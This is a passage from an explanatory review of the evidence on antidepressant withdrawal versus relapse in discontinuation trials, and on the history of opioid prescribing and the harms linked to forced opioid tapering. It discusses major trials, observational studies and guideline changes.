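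The argument became public in February 2018, when Wendy Burn, president of Britain's Royal College of Psychiatrists, and a colleague wrote to *The Times* that in the vast majority of patients, unpleasant symptoms cleared within two weeks after stopping antidepressants. A group of academics, clinicians and patients made a formal complaint, which the College rejected. Later that year, James Davies and John Read reported in a review (published in print in 2019) that 56% of people who stopped had withdrawal symptoms, and nearly half of those called them severe.

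In May 2019 the College changed its position, accepting that withdrawal could be severe and long-lasting for some people, and asked for new guidance. That September Public Health England, then the government's public health agency, published a review of dependence on prescribed medicines. The agency found that 7.3 million adults in England, about one in six, had received an antidepressant in a single year, and it recommended a national helpline for people having trouble with withdrawal. The following month NICE revised its advice to say that symptoms vary widely and sometimes last for months. Burn, Horowitz and others later wrote the College's guide to stopping antidepressants.

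People still confuse withdrawal with addiction. In May 2026 the American health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., compared a relative's withdrawal from an SSRI with his own from heroin. According to 虎嗅网, doctors rejected the comparison but conceded that research on stopping antidepressants had fallen far behind their use.

### How a trial can count withdrawal as relapse

Most of the evidence for long-term treatment comes from randomised discontinuation trials. Researchers recruit people who have recovered on an antidepressant, keep half of them on it, switch the others to a placebo, and count the relapses in each group. Neither the participants nor their doctors know who is taking which. *Discontinuation of psychotropic medication*, a review of several classes of drug, reports that typically about 40% relapse on placebo and 20% on the antidepressant.

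A larger analysis from November 2026 found a similar pattern. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review and network meta-analysis looking at efficacy*, the psychiatrist Sameer Jauhar notes that about 62% of people who continued their antidepressants stayed improved, compared with 45% of those who switched to placebo. He adds that more than half the trials in the main analysis were at high risk of bias, and that they typically followed people for only about six months.

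This design is flawed because switching to placebo causes withdrawal as well as removing the drug's benefit, and only the placebo group goes through it. Low mood, anxiety, tiredness and poor concentration are among the most common withdrawal symptoms, and they are also symptoms of depression. A symptom questionnaire therefore cannot distinguish withdrawal from relapse.

In a hypothetical trial with 100 people in each group, the drug no longer does anything to prevent depression, and 20 people in each group relapse during the year. In the placebo group, withdrawal gives another 12 people two weeks of low mood and bad sleep, which the researchers mistake for relapse. The researchers therefore count 32 relapses on placebo and 20 on the drug. The drug prevented no relapses, but these counts make it look as if it prevented more than a third of them (12 out of 32).

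A drug that really did prevent 12 relapses, and caused no withdrawal, would produce the same totals. Timing might tell the two apart:

| Invented trial, 100 people per group | Relapses in weeks 1–12 | Relapses in weeks 13–52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed on the drug | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Switched to placebo; drug useless, withdrawal counted as relapse | 17 | 15 | 32 |
| Switched to placebo; drug protective, no withdrawal | 8 | 24 | 32 |

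If the extra relapses in the placebo group are all misread withdrawal, they will come soon after the switch to placebo, and the two groups will then relapse at similar rates. If the drug was protecting people, the placebo group will keep relapsing faster all year. Both could happen in the same trial.

Fast tapers make the problem worse. *An assessment of the reporting of tapering methods in antidepressant discontinuation trials* covers 22 trials that tapered the drug. In 19, the taper lasted between one and eight weeks, most commonly four. These trials typically cut the dose by 25–50% at a time. Other trials stopped the drug overnight. Moncrieff and colleagues note that some researchers have repeated their analyses without the first few weeks after the switch. This excludes the relapses most likely to be withdrawal, but it also excludes some genuine relapses and doesn't remove withdrawal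 that starts late or lasts for months.

Withdrawal can also break a trial's blinding. A participant who starts to feel electric-shock sensations in her head can guess that her capsules no longer contain the drug. If her doctor has told her for years that she needs it, she may then expect to become depressed, which could worsen her mood.

### Relapses that come late

*Trial of Discontinuation vs Maintenance of Antidepressants in Primary Care* (Lewis, Marston and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of ANTLER, the trial at the centre of this dispute. The 478 participants came from 150 English general practices. All had taken citalopram, fluoxetine, sertraline or mirtazapine for at least nine months, had recovered from their last depression and felt well enough to think about stopping. Almost three-quarters had been on antidepressants for more than three years, so they were closer to ordinary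 long-term patients than the participants in most earlier trials, who had typically taken the drug for three to eight months.

The researchers assigned 238 people to continue and 240 to stop. For most drugs, people in the stopping group took half their usual dose for a month, then that half dose every other day for another month, and then placebo. Fluoxetine leaves the body slowly, so people on it reached placebo a month sooner. Everyone's capsules looked the same.

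Over the year, 56% of the stopping group relapsed, compared with 39% of the group that continued. Among people who had not yet relapsed, those in the stopping group were about twice as likely to relapse at any given time as those in the other group.

Some of these relapses could easily have been withdrawal. To count as relapsed, a participant had to report at least two weeks of low mood or loss of interest, plus one further symptom such as tiredness, poor concentration or disturbed sleep, and a bad fortnight of withdrawal would meet that definition. At 12 weeks, about a month after most of the stopping group had taken their last active capsule, that group had more depression than the group that continued (6.3 against 4.1 on the PHQ-9, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27) and more withdrawal symptoms (3.1 against 1.3, from a list of 15). Relapse and withdrawal would both produce this pattern.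 Medical Xpress (2021) reports that only half of those who relapsed after stopping chose to go back on an antidepressant, perhaps because some of the relapses, or the withdrawal symptoms, were fairly mild.

Defenders of long-term treatment reply that many relapses come too late to be withdrawal. In the stopping group, half the relapses with a known date came after 13.3 weeks and a quarter came after 26.6 weeks, when participants had been on placebo for at least four months. A comparison with the group that continued treatment is more informative, and the published figures allow a rough one. In the stopping group, about 138 people reached six months without a relapse, and about 33 of them (24%) relapsed later in the year. In the continuing group, about 167 reached six months without a relapse, and about 21 of them (13%) relapsed later in the year. These counts ignore dropouts, and the cut-off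 falls about a week later in the continuing group, but neither problem is likely to explain such a large gap.

In the invented trial of a useless drug, the two groups relapsed at the same rate once withdrawal had passed. In ANTLER, the group that stopped still relapsed at a higher rate after that point, so the drugs probably were preventing some depression. But by the same rough count, about three-quarters of the extra relapses came in the first six months, when withdrawal could account for some of them. ANTLER therefore supports a real benefit from continuing, but that benefit may be a good deal smaller than the difference between 56% and 39%.

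*Continuing antidepressants or not*, a critique from Australia, argues that long-term use may just be preventing withdrawal. Withdrawal could explain ANTLER's late relapses only if it fairly often caused new spells of depression four or more months after the last dose. Some patients do describe something like this, but it seems more plausible that stopping a drug to which the brain has adapted sets off a genuine relapse in some people, which Horowitz and Taylor also consider possible. A slower taper might have prevented such relapses, but ANTLER tested only one short taper, so it cannot show whether a slower one would have. It also left out paroxetine and venlafaxine, partly because of their withdrawal symptoms, so its results may not apply to people taking the drugs that are hardest to stop.

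Repeated measurements of the same person can distinguish withdrawal from relapse more clearly than a count of relapses. Researchers led by Michael Hengartner followed 32 adults for 26 weeks as they tapered an antidepressant. Nervousness, irritability and mood swings increased when people cut their dose and eased when they kept it steady, according to News.at's *Absetzen von Antidepressiva kann Entzugssymptome auslösen* (2026). Depression doesn't usually rise and fall with a tapering schedule. Hengartner concludes that most people who feel worse soon after a cut need a slower taper with smaller steps rather than more of the drug. The study was small, though, and the participants presumably knew when their dose had changed, so worry about each cut could have produced the same pattern.

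### Helping people to stop

Advice alone does little to get patients to stop. In a Dutch trial, Eveleigh, Muskens and colleagues (2017, *Withdrawal of unnecessary antidepressant medication*) found that 6% of patients successfully stopped their antidepressant when their doctor had received a recommendation to stop it, compared with 8% under usual care. More patients relapsed in the recommendation group (26% against 13%). This difference may be chance, since there were only 28 relapses, but withdrawal is unlikely to explain it because the gap was about the same among patients who had kept taking the drug.

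REDUCE, the trial by Kendrick and colleagues, offered much more help to people who already wanted to stop. It recruited 330 long-term users through 131 British general practices. None was depressed at the start, and their doctors did not think them at high risk of relapse. All could have a doctor or nurse review their treatment. Those in half the practices also had access to a website about stopping, and three phone calls from a mental health worker who checked on the taper and discussed withdrawal and relapse.

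After six months, 45.5% of patients with the extra support had been off antidepressants for at least two months, compared with 41.9% of those with only the review. The difference was far from statistically significant. The supported group had slightly fewer depressive symptoms (4.0 against 5.0 on the PHQ-9) and slightly fewer withdrawal symptoms, but patients knew which kind of help they were getting, which may have affected their answers. The website and calls therefore added little. The high success rate in both groups is more striking, given how few people stopped in the Dutch trial, but REDUCE's patients had volunteered to try stopping, and only 4.9% of those invited enrolled.

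Few of these patients became seriously depressed. At six months, 17% of the group given only the review had a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more, a common threshold for possible major depression, compared with 11% of the supported group. Both figures are far below ANTLER's 56%, but some patients in REDUCE had not stopped their antidepressants, and about 40% had never had an earlier episode of depression. ANTLER also counted any two-week spell of depression over a year, whereas REDUCE measured symptoms at one point in time. A patient who asks about her chance of relapse could therefore hear very different figures from doctors who have read different trials.

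Even with a doctor's help, it can be hard to know whether to continue a taper. *Toolkit to prompt and support stopping antidepressants in general practice* reports interviews with patients in RELEASE, an Australian trial. A woman in her seventies, on antidepressants for more than ten years, became very emotional and anxious about five weeks into her taper. Her doctor said it was not the right time but she could try for another couple of weeks. She got worse and gave up. Five weeks is late for withdrawal to begin after a single cut, but not if she was still reducing her dose. She may have been relapsing, or she may have needed a slower taper.

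The latest comparison of ways to stop antidepressants is a network meta-analysis by Zaccoletti and colleagues, published in December 2025. This method combines trials of many treatments, so it can compare two that no trial tested against each other. The analysis pooled 76 trials with 17,379 participants, most of whom had recovered from depression. It defined a slow taper as one that took more than four weeks.

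| Approach | Risk of relapse relative to stopping abruptly | Plausible range | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at the standard dose | 0.51 | 0.46–0.58 | Moderate |
| Slow taper with psychological support | 0.52 | 0.38–0.72 | Moderate |
| Fast taper with psychological support | 0.52 | 0.27–1.01 | Low |
| Slow taper alone | 0.81 | 0.56–1.18 | Low |

Zaccoletti and colleagues conclude that a slow taper with psychological support prevents relapse as well as staying on the drug does, but the evidence for this is thin. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review and network meta-analysis of antidepressant deprescribing strategies*, Jauhar points out that less than 5% of the sample tapered this way, and that between a quarter and more than half of the people in those groups were still taking antidepressants or had restarted them. The result may therefore partly show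 that people on antidepressants relapse less. Science Media Centre España adds that participants in the trials of psychological therapy knew whether they were receiving it, which may have made it look more effective.

If most of the relapses recorded after an abrupt stop were misread withdrawal, a gentle enough taper should bring the risk close to that of continuing. Slow tapering alone had an estimated relapse risk about 1.6 times that of continuing, which is lower than the risk after an abrupt stop. But the range is so wide that slow tapering might remove most of the extra risk or none of it. A five-week taper also counts as slow here, though it is fast by the standards of those who think withdrawal is the main problem, and the trials recorded withdrawal symptoms poorly.

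### How common withdrawal is

Two large reviews offer alternatives to the 2019 figure of 56%. Henssler and colleagues (2024), in *Incidence of antidepressant discontinuation symptoms*, found at least one symptom in 31% of people who stopped an antidepressant and 17% of people who stopped a placebo. They attributed the difference, about 15% or one person in six or seven, to the drug, and estimated that about 3% had severe symptoms.

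*Incidence and Nature of Antidepressant Discontinuation Symptoms* (Kalfas et al., 2025) reviewed 50 studies with nearly 18,000 participants. A week after stopping, people had on average about one more symptom than those who had continued the drug or stopped a placebo. The usual threshold for a withdrawal syndrome is four. Dizziness was the most common symptom. Kalfas and colleagues found no link between stopping and low mood, and concluded that depression appearing later is a sign of relapse.

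Moncrieff and colleagues re-examined the studies Henssler's team had used. Only 16 of the 62 groups of patients came from research designed mainly to study withdrawal. Most of the rest came from trials of whether the drugs worked, many funded by manufacturers, in which researchers recorded withdrawal symptoms only if patients mentioned them. Patients report far fewer problems this way than when someone asks them about each symptom on a list. The most common observation period was only two weeks. Moncrieff and colleagues also found errors, including 947 people counted twice. When they kept only the five studies in which researchers asked about withdrawal systematically, with 601 participants, the share with symptoms rose to 55%, with a plausible range of 31% to 81%.

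Henssler's team replied in Baethge, Bschor and Henssler (2025), *Double counting, double standards*, that this reanalysis excluded 97% of the patients and ignored the placebo results. Both sides have a point. Asking about symptoms systematically is clearly the better method, but a checklist of common complaints such as headache and poor sleep will pick up symptoms in almost any group. In REDUCE, patients averaged 12.6 on a withdrawal checklist before they had cut their dose. Those with only a doctor's review had the same average three months later.

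Some of the symptoms in a placebo group are ordinary headaches and bad nights that would have happened anyway. Others are nocebo effects, which are real, unpleasant symptoms caused by expecting harm. Nocebo effects may be one reason surveys and open studies find withdrawal in about 55% of people but double-blind studies in about 30%, according to *Discontinuation of psychotropic medication*. Selection is another, since people who had a bad time are more likely to answer a survey about withdrawal.

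It therefore makes sense to allow for symptoms on placebo, but simple subtraction slightly underestimates withdrawal. Someone who would have had a headache anyway can also have withdrawal, and a count of people with "any symptom" includes her only once. If the two are independent, then

observed share = background + withdrawal × (1 − background)

With an observed rate of 31% and a background rate of 17%, the formula gives a withdrawal rate of 14/83, or about 17%, while subtraction gives 14%. The correction matters more when background symptoms are common. *Do withdrawal symptoms predict depression relapse after antidepressant cessation?* reports four or more symptoms in 50% of people who stopped and 21% of a control group. Subtraction gives 29%, while the formula gives 37%. The study was too small for either number to be precise, since the range around its 29% estimate was 8% to 72%.

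The more serious objection to subtraction is that no formula can deal with severity. *False reassurances based on inadequate data not helpful* argues that a mild headache after a placebo should not cancel out dizziness so bad that someone falls over. Most withdrawal checklists record only whether a symptom is present. Henssler's own data support this objection. Symptoms of any kind were about twice as common after an antidepressant as after a placebo, but severe withdrawal was almost five times as common.

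The 3% estimate for severe withdrawal is weak. In 11 of the 19 studies, "severe" meant that the person had left the trial because of a side effect or had a serious adverse event, such as a hospital admission. Someone who spent three weeks at home too dizzy to work might meet neither test. The survey figure, in which nearly half of those with symptoms called them severe, is biased upward because people who had suffered badly were the most likely to respond. The true figure for ordinary patients very probably lies between the two, and even 3% would mean 30,000 people for every million who stop.

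Most of the uncertainty about long-term users exists because people in the trials had taken the drugs only briefly. The average duration in Henssler's review was 23 weeks, and most participants had taken an antidepressant for a year or more in only nine studies. The critics note that treatment lasted three months or less in ten of the 11 studies behind Kalfas's main result, but four of the five studies in their own reanalysis also involved 12 weeks of treatment or less. If longer use makes withdrawal worse, both reviews understate it for the people most likely to ask about stopping.

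Longer antidepressant use probably makes withdrawal worse. *Short-course antidepressant therapy reduces discontinuation syndrome while maintaining treatment efficacy* describes a trial in which people with persistent indigestion took an antidepressant combined with an antipsychotic for two or four weeks. After stopping, 3.6% of the two-week group and 39.5% of the four-week group had withdrawal symptoms. Most were mild, and this combination is not typical of modern antidepressants, so the result is of little help in comparing one year of use with ten. ANTLER is more useful for that. Its long-term users had nearly two extra withdrawal symptoms 12 weeks after the trial began, even though they had tapered and the trial did not include the two drugs known to be worst. Kalfas's mostly short-term users had about one extra symptom a week after stopping. ANTLER's stopping group also had more depressive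 symptoms at 12 weeks, contrary to what Kalfas found. The two results come from different checklists and time points, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Some researchers in this dispute also have personal commitments. Moncrieff's co-authors include Davies and Read, who wrote the 2019 review, as well as Horowitz and Hengartner. Jauhar, the senior author of the Kalfas review, has received fees from several drug companies. These ties are a reason to trust new data more than another reanalysis of the old trials, though they don't show that anyone is wrong.

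*Disentangling pharmacological and expectation effects in antidepressant discontinuation* describes a planned trial in people who have fully recovered from depression. Some will continue their antidepressant and others will stop, and only some in each group will know which they are doing. Comparing people who knowingly stop with those who stop without knowing it should show how much expectation adds to withdrawal symptoms. Participants will also rate each of 43 symptoms from absent to severe over 13 weeks, so a mild headache will no longer count as much as disabling dizziness.

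## Opioids for chronic pain and the harm of forced tapering

Doctors were slow to recognise benzodiazepine and antidepressant withdrawal, but they had known for generations that opioids can cause addiction. For much of the twentieth century they therefore avoided prescribing opioids for long-term pain. In the 1980s and 1990s many American doctors came to believe that patients in real pain were an exception. When that belief lost support, some health systems cut the doses of people who had taken opioids for years, and this probably harmed some of these patients too.

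### A five-sentence letter

In 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a short letter from Jane Porter and Hershel Jick of Boston University. They had searched the records of 39,946 hospital inpatients, 11,882 of whom had received at least one opioid. Among the opioid recipients with no history of addiction, they found only four well-documented cases of addiction, or about one in 3,000.

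These patients had taken opioids during brief hospital stays, so the figure can't be used to predict what happens when someone with a bad back takes oxycodone at home every day for years. It may also have been too low for the hospital patients. David Juurlink, a drug-safety researcher at the University of Toronto, told CBS News that hospital databases were very limited in 1980 and could have missed cases, including any that came to light after discharge.

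In 2017 Juurlink, Pamela Leung and colleagues published an analysis of all 608 citations of the letter up to that March. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale* reports that 72% of the citing works used the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in people treated with opioids, and that 81% did not mention that the patients had been in hospital. One work described patients with pain and no history of abuse as "literally at no risk for addiction". The journal has since attached a warning to the letter, and Jick has said he regrets how others used it, according to WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers Regrets*.

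*The opioid epidemic*, a recent review that discusses the letter's influence, wrongly describes the four patients as addicted "after leaving the hospital", although Porter and Jick did not track patients after discharge.

The same review describes another reassuring study, this one of long-term opioid users, in which only two of 38 patients misused the drugs. With so few patients, that result is compatible with a true misuse rate anywhere from under 1% to about 18%.

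Juurlink considers the letter the key publication that helped manufacturers convince ordinary doctors. Becker, in an editorial in *The BMJ*, doubts that the letter could have changed medical care by itself and treats it as a symbol of the drug companies' wider influence. Becker's view seems more plausible, since few family doctors choose treatments based on old letters to journals. The letter was useful to manufacturers because they could cite it as a respectable source for a sales claim.

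### Explaining away the signs of addiction

When some patients on opioids showed signs of addiction, doctors could attribute the signs to undertreated pain. In 1989 Weissman and Haddox described a 17-year-old with leukaemia, in hospital with pneumonia and chest pain, whose doctors had prescribed 5 mg of intravenous morphine every four to six hours, as needed. After a few days he was asking for doses early, requesting particular opioids, and moaning and crying to get them. Weissman and Haddox argued that he was not addicted and that his doctors were undertreating his pain. They called his behaviour "pseudoaddiction" and described it as iatrogenic because, they said, doctors had caused it by withholding a drug.

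They may well have been right about this patient. The idea became a problem when others applied it to people with chronic pain, for whom it implied that doctors should respond to drug-seeking by giving more of the drug. Greene and Chambers (2015), in *Pseudoaddiction*, found 224 articles that discussed the concept. None had tested whether pseudoaddiction exists as a condition distinct from addiction, and 206 simply accepted it. Of the 18 that examined the idea, 12 supported it, including all four that disclosed drug-company funding.

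One way supporters proposed to tell pseudoaddiction from addiction was to ask why the patient wanted the drug. Under a 2003 scheme, both conditions had the same list of symptoms, and the diagnosis was pseudoaddiction if the patient was trying to control pain. But people can be both addicted and in pain, and pain is a nearly universal symptom of opioid withdrawal. A patient who hurts between doses may therefore need a higher dose or may be in withdrawal from the last one.

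The other way was to raise the dose and see whether the behaviour stopped. Greene and Chambers point out that people with an addiction also stop seeking drugs, at least for a while, once they have them. The test fails because the result would be the same under either explanation. Ruth learned so little from her good night after restarting her sleeping pill for the same reason.

Some supporters later had doubts. In 2011 Passik and colleagues wrote that the term had come to be used more broadly than intended, and that many pain specialists had learned from experience that raising the dose is often not the best way to reduce pain.

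### Commercial amplification and honest oversight

OxyContin, a slow-release form of oxycodone made by Purdue Pharma, went on sale in 1996. Citations of Porter and Jick's letter more than doubled that year. The timing alone doesn't prove that marketing caused the increase, because professional campaigns for better pain treatment were also growing. But according to an encyclopedia article about the letter, *Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics*, Purdue trained its sales staff to cite it when telling doctors that the risk of addiction was under 1%. In 2007 OxyContin's manufacturer and three executives pleaded guilty to federal charges of misleading regulators, doctors and patients about the risk of addiction.

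Companies also supported academic writing. Of the 224 articles on pseudoaddiction, 22 disclosed drug-company support, and nine of those named Purdue. *Imagine the Possibilities Pain Coalition and Opioid Marketing to Veterans*, a 2025 study of industry-linked material, describes an article on treating soldiers and veterans that acknowledged rising opioid misuse but assured readers that clinics could manage it. The article's example was a special clinic at a veterans' hospital in Philadelphia. That clinic had reported signs of misuse in 51% of its patients, and about a third of those cases remained unresolved after staff intervened. Doctors probably sent their most worrying patients there, so these rates are not typical, but they are poor evidence that clinics could manage misuse.

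Doctors who mistook benzodiazepine withdrawal for anxiety mostly made an honest mistake. In the opioid case, a company with a financial interest took a narrow finding, left out its limits and paid people to repeat it. The distinction is not absolute, since benzodiazepine makers also profited from the doctors' mistake, and antidepressant makers funded the panels that preferred "discontinuation syndrome" to "withdrawal".

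Most people who repeated the reassurance about opioids were probably sincere. About nine in ten of the articles on pseudoaddiction disclosed no company funding, though disclosure may have been incomplete. Many doctors had seen patients in terrible pain and wanted to believe they could treat it safely.

Better observation can correct an honest oversight, as the controlled studies of benzodiazepine withdrawal did. When commercial interests have amplified a claim, readers also need to trace it back to the original data and find out who was studied and who paid. The hundreds of works that cited Porter and Jick looked like broad agreement, but their evidence on this point came from one search of hospital records. The same check is worth making when AI companies publish their own figures on dependence.

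Researchers still don't know how many patients with chronic pain become addicted to opioids. Nobody knew in 1996 either, so sales representatives could not honestly have given a rate. Greene and Chambers cite a review in which estimates ranged from 0 to 50%, partly because researchers defined addiction differently. A later study found that 35% of patients on long-term opioid therapy had met the criteria for an opioid use disorder at some point in their lives, and this figure barely changed when the researchers excluded tolerance and withdrawal from the criteria.

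Meanwhile, the amount of opioids that American outpatient pharmacies dispensed rose by almost half between 2000 and 2009, and deaths from opioid overdose rose from 4,030 in 1999 to 16,651 in 2010. Many of those who died had never been pain patients, since people often sold their prescribed opioids or gave them away.

### How a guideline became a limit

In 2016 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a guideline on prescribing opioids for chronic pain. It measured doses of any opioid in morphine milligram equivalents (MME), the amount of morphine with a similar effect, so 20 mg of oxycodone counts as 30 MME. The CDC urged caution about raising any patient's dose above 50 MME a day and advised doctors to avoid reaching 90 without good reason. For patients already on opioids, it recommended tapering if the benefits no longer outweighed the harms.

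That advice left the decision to the doctor and patient. *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change* (Larochelle, Lodi and colleagues, 2022) describes how some states and health systems replaced it with strict dose limits, applied with few exceptions and regardless of a patient's own risk. A patient who had been stable on 120 MME for ten years could find that her doctor would no longer prescribe that dose.

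The case for limits relied on evidence that people on higher doses overdose more often. But that evidence compares different people, so it doesn't show that one person becomes safer when her doctor cuts a dose her body has adapted to. She may go into withdrawal, have more pain than before, and turn to illegal opioids. As her dose falls she also loses tolerance, so her old dose could now kill her. She may also lose her doctor, since the CDC's later review of the evidence cites a study that linked tapering with care ending afterward.

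By 2019, many reports had described withdrawal, worse pain and suicidal thoughts after forced tapers. That year the FDA warned about the harm from stopping opioids suddenly, and required new labelling that told prescribers to taper gradually and to fit the taper to the patient. *No Shortcuts to Safer Opioid Prescribing*, whose authors had also written the CDC guideline, gave a similar warning. In September the Department of Health and Human Services issued a tapering guide that emphasised close follow-up and psychological support.

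### What happened after doses fell

Oliva, Bowe and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between stopping prescriptions for opioids, length of opioid treatment, and overdose*, studied 1,394,102 American veterans who had an opioid prescription between October 2012 and September 2014. More than half stopped during the study, and 2,887 of the veterans died of overdose or suicide. Those who stopped were more likely to die in these ways than those who continued, and the ratio rose with the length of treatment:

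| Length of treatment before stopping | Risk of death from overdose or suicide, relative to continuing |
|---|---|
| 30 days or less | 1.67 |
| 31–90 days | 2.80 |
| 91–400 days | 3.95 |
| More than 400 days | 6.77 |

Death rates rose immediately after patients stopped and fell over the next three to 12 months. They also rose immediately after patients started.

Physical dependence would produce this pattern, because people who have taken an opioid for longer have adapted to it more. But the 67% higher risk in the first row of the table suggests that something else was also involved. Someone who takes an opioid for two weeks after an operation has had little time to become dependent, so withdrawal is unlikely to explain much of that increase. Dividing the other ratios by 1.67 would not remove this other influence, because almost everyone stops after a short course, whereas a doctor who ends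 a treatment of more than 400 days usually has a reason, which may itself be dangerous. *Stopping opioid treatment linked to increased risk of death from overdose* (ACP Internist, 2020) notes that the study could not account for why patients stopped.

*Association of Dose Tapering With Overdose or Mental Health Crisis* (Agnoli, Xing and colleagues, 2021) examined dose reductions as well as complete stops. It used insurance records for 113,618 Americans who had taken a stable dose of at least 50 MME a day for a year, and counted any reduction of 15% or more as a taper. Patients had 9.3 overdose events per 100 person-years after tapering, compared with 5.5 in periods without tapering, an adjusted ratio of 1.68. (One person-year is one person followed for one year.) They had 7.6 mental health crises, such as a suicide attempt or an emergency visit for depression, per 100 person-years after tapering,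 compared with 3.3 in periods without it.

The "overdose events" included hospital visits for alcohol intoxication and drug withdrawal, according to UC Davis Health's *Is reducing opioids for pain patients linked to higher rates of overdose* (2021). Since tapering can cause withdrawal, the ratio of 1.68 overstates the increase in overdoses. Larochelle and colleagues give that study's ratios as 1.3 for overdose and 2.4 for suicide attempts.

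Patients who started on higher doses or whose doses fell faster faced greater risks. But Agnoli and colleagues found higher rates of harm at every tapering speed above 10% a month than at slower speeds, so the danger was not limited to very abrupt cuts.

### Who gets tapered

Doctors are more likely to taper a patient who is already in trouble. If a patient runs out of pills early, or arrives at an appointment intoxicated, the doctor may reduce the dose. If she later overdoses, a database will record a taper followed by an overdose, even if the taper made no difference. This is confounding, in which a third factor (here, the patient's existing trouble) affects both the treatment and the outcome.

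Imagine 1,000 patients on opioids, 100 of whom have started to misuse them. Suppose that 10% of the misusers and 1% of the others will overdose within a year, whatever their doctors do. The doctors taper 50% of the misusers and 10% of the others.

| Invented example; tapering has no effect | Misusers | Others | Expected overdoses | Overdose rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tapered | 50 | 90 | 5.9 | 4.2% |
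| Not tapered | 50 | 810 | 13.1 | 1.5% |

The tapered patients overdose almost three times as often as the untapered patients, although tapering had no effect on their risk. Researchers can adjust for misuse if a doctor recorded it, but doctors often suspect misuse without entering a diagnosis.

Larochelle and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by excluding patients with signs of misuse, such as early refills, many prescribers or a diagnosis of substance use. That left 199,836 people who had taken at least 50 MME a day at a steady dose for six months. Insurance records do not label tapers, so researchers can recognise one only after the dose has been falling for a while, and it is unclear how to classify anyone who overdoses before then. To deal with this, the team entered each period of treatment three times, as a taper, an abrupt stop and a steady dose, and dropped each copy when the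 patient's actual doses no longer matched it.

Over about ten months, 1.10% of the tapering group had an overdose or a suicidal event, compared with 0.96% of those on a steady dose, or roughly one extra event for every 670 people tapered. The risk ratio was 1.15, with a plausible range from 1.04 to 1.27. The ratio for abrupt stopping was 1.34, but so few people stopped abruptly that the plausible range included no difference. Tapering appeared most dangerous at the highest doses, with a ratio of 1.31 for people on 200 MME or more and no clear increase for those below 90.

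Larochelle and colleagues conclude that confounding and other biases may explain at least part of the greater harm found in earlier studies. This is probably right, but their estimate of 1.15 may be too low for patients tapered against their will. Insurance records don't show who wanted a taper. If voluntary tapers are fairly safe and forced ones are dangerous, an average of the two will understate the danger of forced ones. The study also excluded people with addictions, who may be the most likely to turn to street drugs when a prescription ends.

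In *Long-term Risk of Overdose or Mental Health Crisis After Opioid Dose Tapering*, Fenton, Magnan and colleagues (2022) studied 19,377 patients from Agnoli's study whose doses had fallen, comparing the same patients before the taper and in the second year after it began. Overdoses rose from 2.0 to 2.8 per 100 person-years and mental health crises from 3.0 to 4.4, although the researchers had expected patients to be safer once they had settled on a lower dose.

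This design controls for anything constant about a person, such as a long history of depression, but not for trouble that began shortly before the taper and led to it. The "before" period may also have been unusually calm, because patients needed a year on a steady dose to enter the study. This second problem is less worrying because Fenton and colleagues still found higher risks after tapering when they included patients who had not initially tapered.

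Their results also varied with patients' doses a year after the taper began. Patients whose dose was back near its original level had almost twice their earlier overdose rate, while those who had stopped completely had no clear increase. Changing the dose may itself be dangerous, because patients lose tolerance and then return to a larger amount. Alternatively, the patients who stopped may have been in better health, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

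| Study | Patients | Comparison | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agnoli and colleagues | 113,618 on a stable dose of 50 MME or more | Periods after tapering and periods without it | 1.68 for overdose, intoxication or withdrawal |
| Fenton and colleagues | 19,377 who tapered | The same patients before tapering and in the second year after it began | 1.40 for overdose |
| Larochelle and colleagues | 199,836 on 50 MME or more, without signs of misuse | Tapering and a steady dose | 1.15 for overdose or a suicidal event |

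Results from other groups of patients are more favourable to tapering. In British Columbia, *Discontinuation and tapering of prescribed opioids and risk of overdose* (2022) found more overdoses after people without an opioid use disorder stopped opioids, but no link between tapering and overdose. About 70% of the patients took less than 50 MME, and the study counted reductions as small as 10% as tapers, so many of them were probably gentle.

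A 2025 American study, *Association Between Opioid Dosage Tapering and Opioid Overdose*, followed people who had recently reached long-term use at high doses. Those who began tapering within three months had fewer overdoses over the next year. Confounding could make tapering look safer here, since doctors may taper early when a patient's pain is already improving. But the finding also makes sense if tapering is easier before people have fully adapted to the drug. A dose limit may therefore be reasonable for a new patient but harmful for someone who has been above it for ten years.

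More observational studies based on administrative data will not settle how opioid tapering affects long-term harm, because such data seldom show why a dose fell. *Does Opioid Tapering Reduce Long-Term Opioid-Related Harms*, by Dhillon, Gou and colleagues, covers 15 observational studies with 826,726 participants, and 14 of them used administrative data.

In its revised guideline, the CDC (2022) removed the numerical dose thresholds from its main recommendations and stated that its advice was not a set of inflexible standards. It told doctors not to stop opioids abruptly or cut high doses quickly unless the patient's life was in danger, for example from an impending overdose. For people who had taken opioids for a year or more, it suggested reductions of 10% a month or slower.

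The CDC reviewed mixed evidence on stopping opioids. In one study, people who stayed off opioids for at least three months had about half the risk of overdose, though people who manage this are probably doing well in other ways. Another study found fewer overdoses but more suicides after stopping. There was no consistent evidence that dose limits made patients already on long-term opioids safer, as they were meant to.

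### Tapering by choice

Randomised trials avoid selection bias in who gets tapered, because chance decides who is offered help. *Reducing Opioid Use for Chronic Pain With a Group-Based Intervention* (Sandhu, Booth and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest of these trials, I-WOTCH, which recruited 608 adults in England who took strong opioids for chronic non-cancer pain. Their average age was 61, and about 60% had been on opioids for more than five years.

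Half the participants received usual care with a self-help booklet and a relaxation CD. The others were offered three full-day group meetings, led by a nurse and someone with chronic pain who had experience of opioid tapering. The meetings covered withdrawal and ways to manage pain without drugs. Each person in this group then had two individual consultations and two phone calls with a nurse, and the two of them decided together whether to taper. The whole programme took about 17 hours over eight to ten weeks.

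The standard schedule cut 10% of the original dose each week until 30% remained, and then 10% of the remaining dose each week, so the taper changed from linear to hyperbolic. Someone on 100 mg of morphine would reach 30 mg after seven weeks, then 27 mg and 24.3 mg over the next two. This schedule is much faster than the CDC's 10% a month, but nurses could adjust it.

| I-WOTCH after 12 months | Supported group | Usual care |
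|---|---|---|
| Stopped opioids | 29% | 7% |
| Cut the dose by at least half | 57% | 27% |
| Change in pain interference (negative is better) | −4.1 | −3.2 |

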